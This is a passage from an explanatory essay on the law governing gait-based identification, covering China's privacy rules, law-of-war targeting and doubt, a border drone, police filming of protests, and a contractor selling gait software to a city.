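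China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 probably covers identification by gait and pose. It classes biometrics as sensitive information without listing specific traits, and requires separate consent when consent is the legal basis for using them. Article 26 covers any equipment that identifies people in public places, and limits its use to public security unless the person separately agrees otherwise. This restricts shopping centres much more than the police, whose ordinary work is public security. The law also binds state bodies, but lets them skip notifying people when notice would obstruct their duties.

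China also has a voluntary national standard specifically for gait data, GB/T 41773, published in 2022, which sets requirements for how organisations collect, store and use the data. Since April 2025 a separate regulation has required operators of public security cameras to keep their footage for at least 30 days, so police have at least a month of footage of people walking to search.

### Targeting in war

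Most of these privacy laws do not apply to an army at war, but it still has duties to the people it might attack, set out mainly in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, do everything feasible to verify their targets, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is a civilian. If in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

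The United States has not ratified the Protocol. Its Defense Department revised its law of war manual in July 2023 to state that commanders must presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. The UK ratified it but declared that it applies the presumption only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information.

No treaty states, as a percentage, how much doubt about a target makes an attack unlawful. In *Galić* (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a person in the attacker's position, with the information then available, could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. An alert from the watchtower, with no other evidence, would fail that test because only 3% of such alerts would be right.

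Stronger evidence of identity would still leave another gap, because a match helps establish who a person is, while the law depends on his status or conduct. Suppose the software and other evidence make it 95% likely that the man on the road is the lorry driver, and intelligence makes it 80% likely that the driver is a fighter. If the two are independent, the chance that the man is the driver and the driver is a fighter is 76%. Better recognition could raise this to 80% at most. The remaining doubt comes from the intelligence that put the driver on the watch list, which may have come from an informant with a grudge.

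A match can still help when it adds to independent evidence. In the Abbottabad example, which used an invented rate of false matches among lookalikes, a match raised the probability that the Pacer was bin Laden from 40% to 81%. Some commanders might find that sufficient, but it is hard to say there is no doubt when there is a 19% chance of killing the wrong man.

The duty to verify may also oblige an army to use the software before it fires. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, which could include any case where the army has a recogniser, a usable recording and time to compare them. If the software finds no match, the commander has more reason to doubt the identification. He can judge how much more only if he knows the error rates for that distance and camera angle, so the people who supply the score need to supply those as well.

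The law of war gives much less protection to someone whom an army films but never attacks. The Fourth Geneva Convention requires an occupying army to respect civilians' persons and honour, but allows whatever measures of control and security the war makes necessary. It dates from 1949 and does not address biometric galleries. The European Convention on Human Rights can protect privacy abroad where a member state controls the territory or the people in it, as the European Court of Human Rights held in 2011 about British troops in Iraq. If the watchtower were British, the shepherd might have a claim under the European Convention. The United States is not a member, and its long-standing position is that the equivalent UN treaty does not apply outside US territory.

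### A drone on the border

Suppose that a border agency flies a drone that compares people walking near the frontier with a gallery of suspected smugglers.

In the EU, the ban on live identification may not apply, because a recital to the AI Act excludes border control areas from publicly accessible spaces. A forest path two kilometres from the border may or may not count as such an area. The high-risk duties will cover the drone from December 2027. Until then, the agency is constrained mainly by data protection law, which requires it to show that scanning every hiker is strictly necessary to find a few smugglers. By the formula used for the watchtower, most of the drone's alerts would be wrong, which weakens the agency's case. If soldiers fly the drone for the border agency, the AI Act still applies, unless the government can argue that the purpose is national security.

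In the United States, no federal statute limits gait identification by such a drone. A single flight over open country is probably not a search, because the Supreme Court held in *Oliver v. United States* (1984) that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in open fields. A border-town resident whom the drone identified every day for months would have a better claim under *Carpenter*. The Baltimore ruling would support that claim, but it does not bind courts along the Mexican border.

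The British consultation proposed that the new law cover Border Force. If Parliament also includes gait, the law could give travellers more specific protection than either the EU or the US now does.

### A protest filmed by police

In the earlier example, a masked woman broke a window during a march, and the police hope to find her among their gait recordings of local activists.

In the EU, police could not lawfully run the search live, because breaking a window is not on the AI Act's list of serious crimes and does not threaten life. If they searched the video the next day, they would probably not need authorisation under the Act, even after December 2027. This would be the first attempt to name a suspect, which the Act exempts if the search rests on objective facts linked to the crime. The gallery would be the obstacle, because police would have to show that it was strictly necessary to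 record the walks of activists whom they did not suspect of anything.

The nearest ruling comes from the European Court of Human Rights. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of his journey online, apparently used face recognition to identify him, and arrested him in the metro days later. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court found that this had violated his rights to private life and free expression. It relied heavily on his protest being peaceful, reasoning that would help the marchers around the woman more than the woman herself. The ruling also matters in the UK, which is still under the court's jurisdiction.

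American police are freer. Filming a march is not a search, and under *Dionisio*, comparing one clip with a gallery probably isn't one either. Carpenter's rule would apply only if police used the software to follow marchers over days. The First Amendment protects the right to protest, but it is hard to enforce against surveillance. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), protesters sued over an Army programme that collected information on civilian political activity. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the plaintiffs showed no specific harm, only that the programme's existence discouraged them. A marcher might do better today, but she would have to find out, and prove, that police had put her gait on file.

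### A contractor selling to a city

Suppose that a company which built gait software for the army offers it to a city's police.

If the city is in the EU, the AI Act applies from the moment of sale, and the software's military origin does not exempt it. From December 2027, a system new to the market will need documentation, stated accuracy figures, and training data that sufficiently represent the people it will be used on. The last requirement could be hard to meet with footage like BRIAR's, since volunteers in two of its collections were overwhelmingly white. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy, so a company could still sell a system that missed 69.3% of the people it looked for if it disclosed that figure.

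If the city is Chicago, Illinois's biometric law doesn't apply, because it exempts contractors working for local government. It also doesn't mention gait. If the city is Los Angeles, California's law lists gait but covers businesses that decide why and how to use personal data. A contractor following the city's instructions is probably not such a business, though that would be harder to argue if it kept the signatures to improve its own product. The Posse Comitatus Act doesn't prevent the sale, because the company is not part of the armed forces.

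San Francisco, Seattle and some other cities require their councils to approve surveillance technology before city departments acquire or use it. A council can make its approval conditional on a maximum gallery size, a deadline for deleting footage and a test on the city's own cameras, and the contractor must accept those terms or lose the sale.
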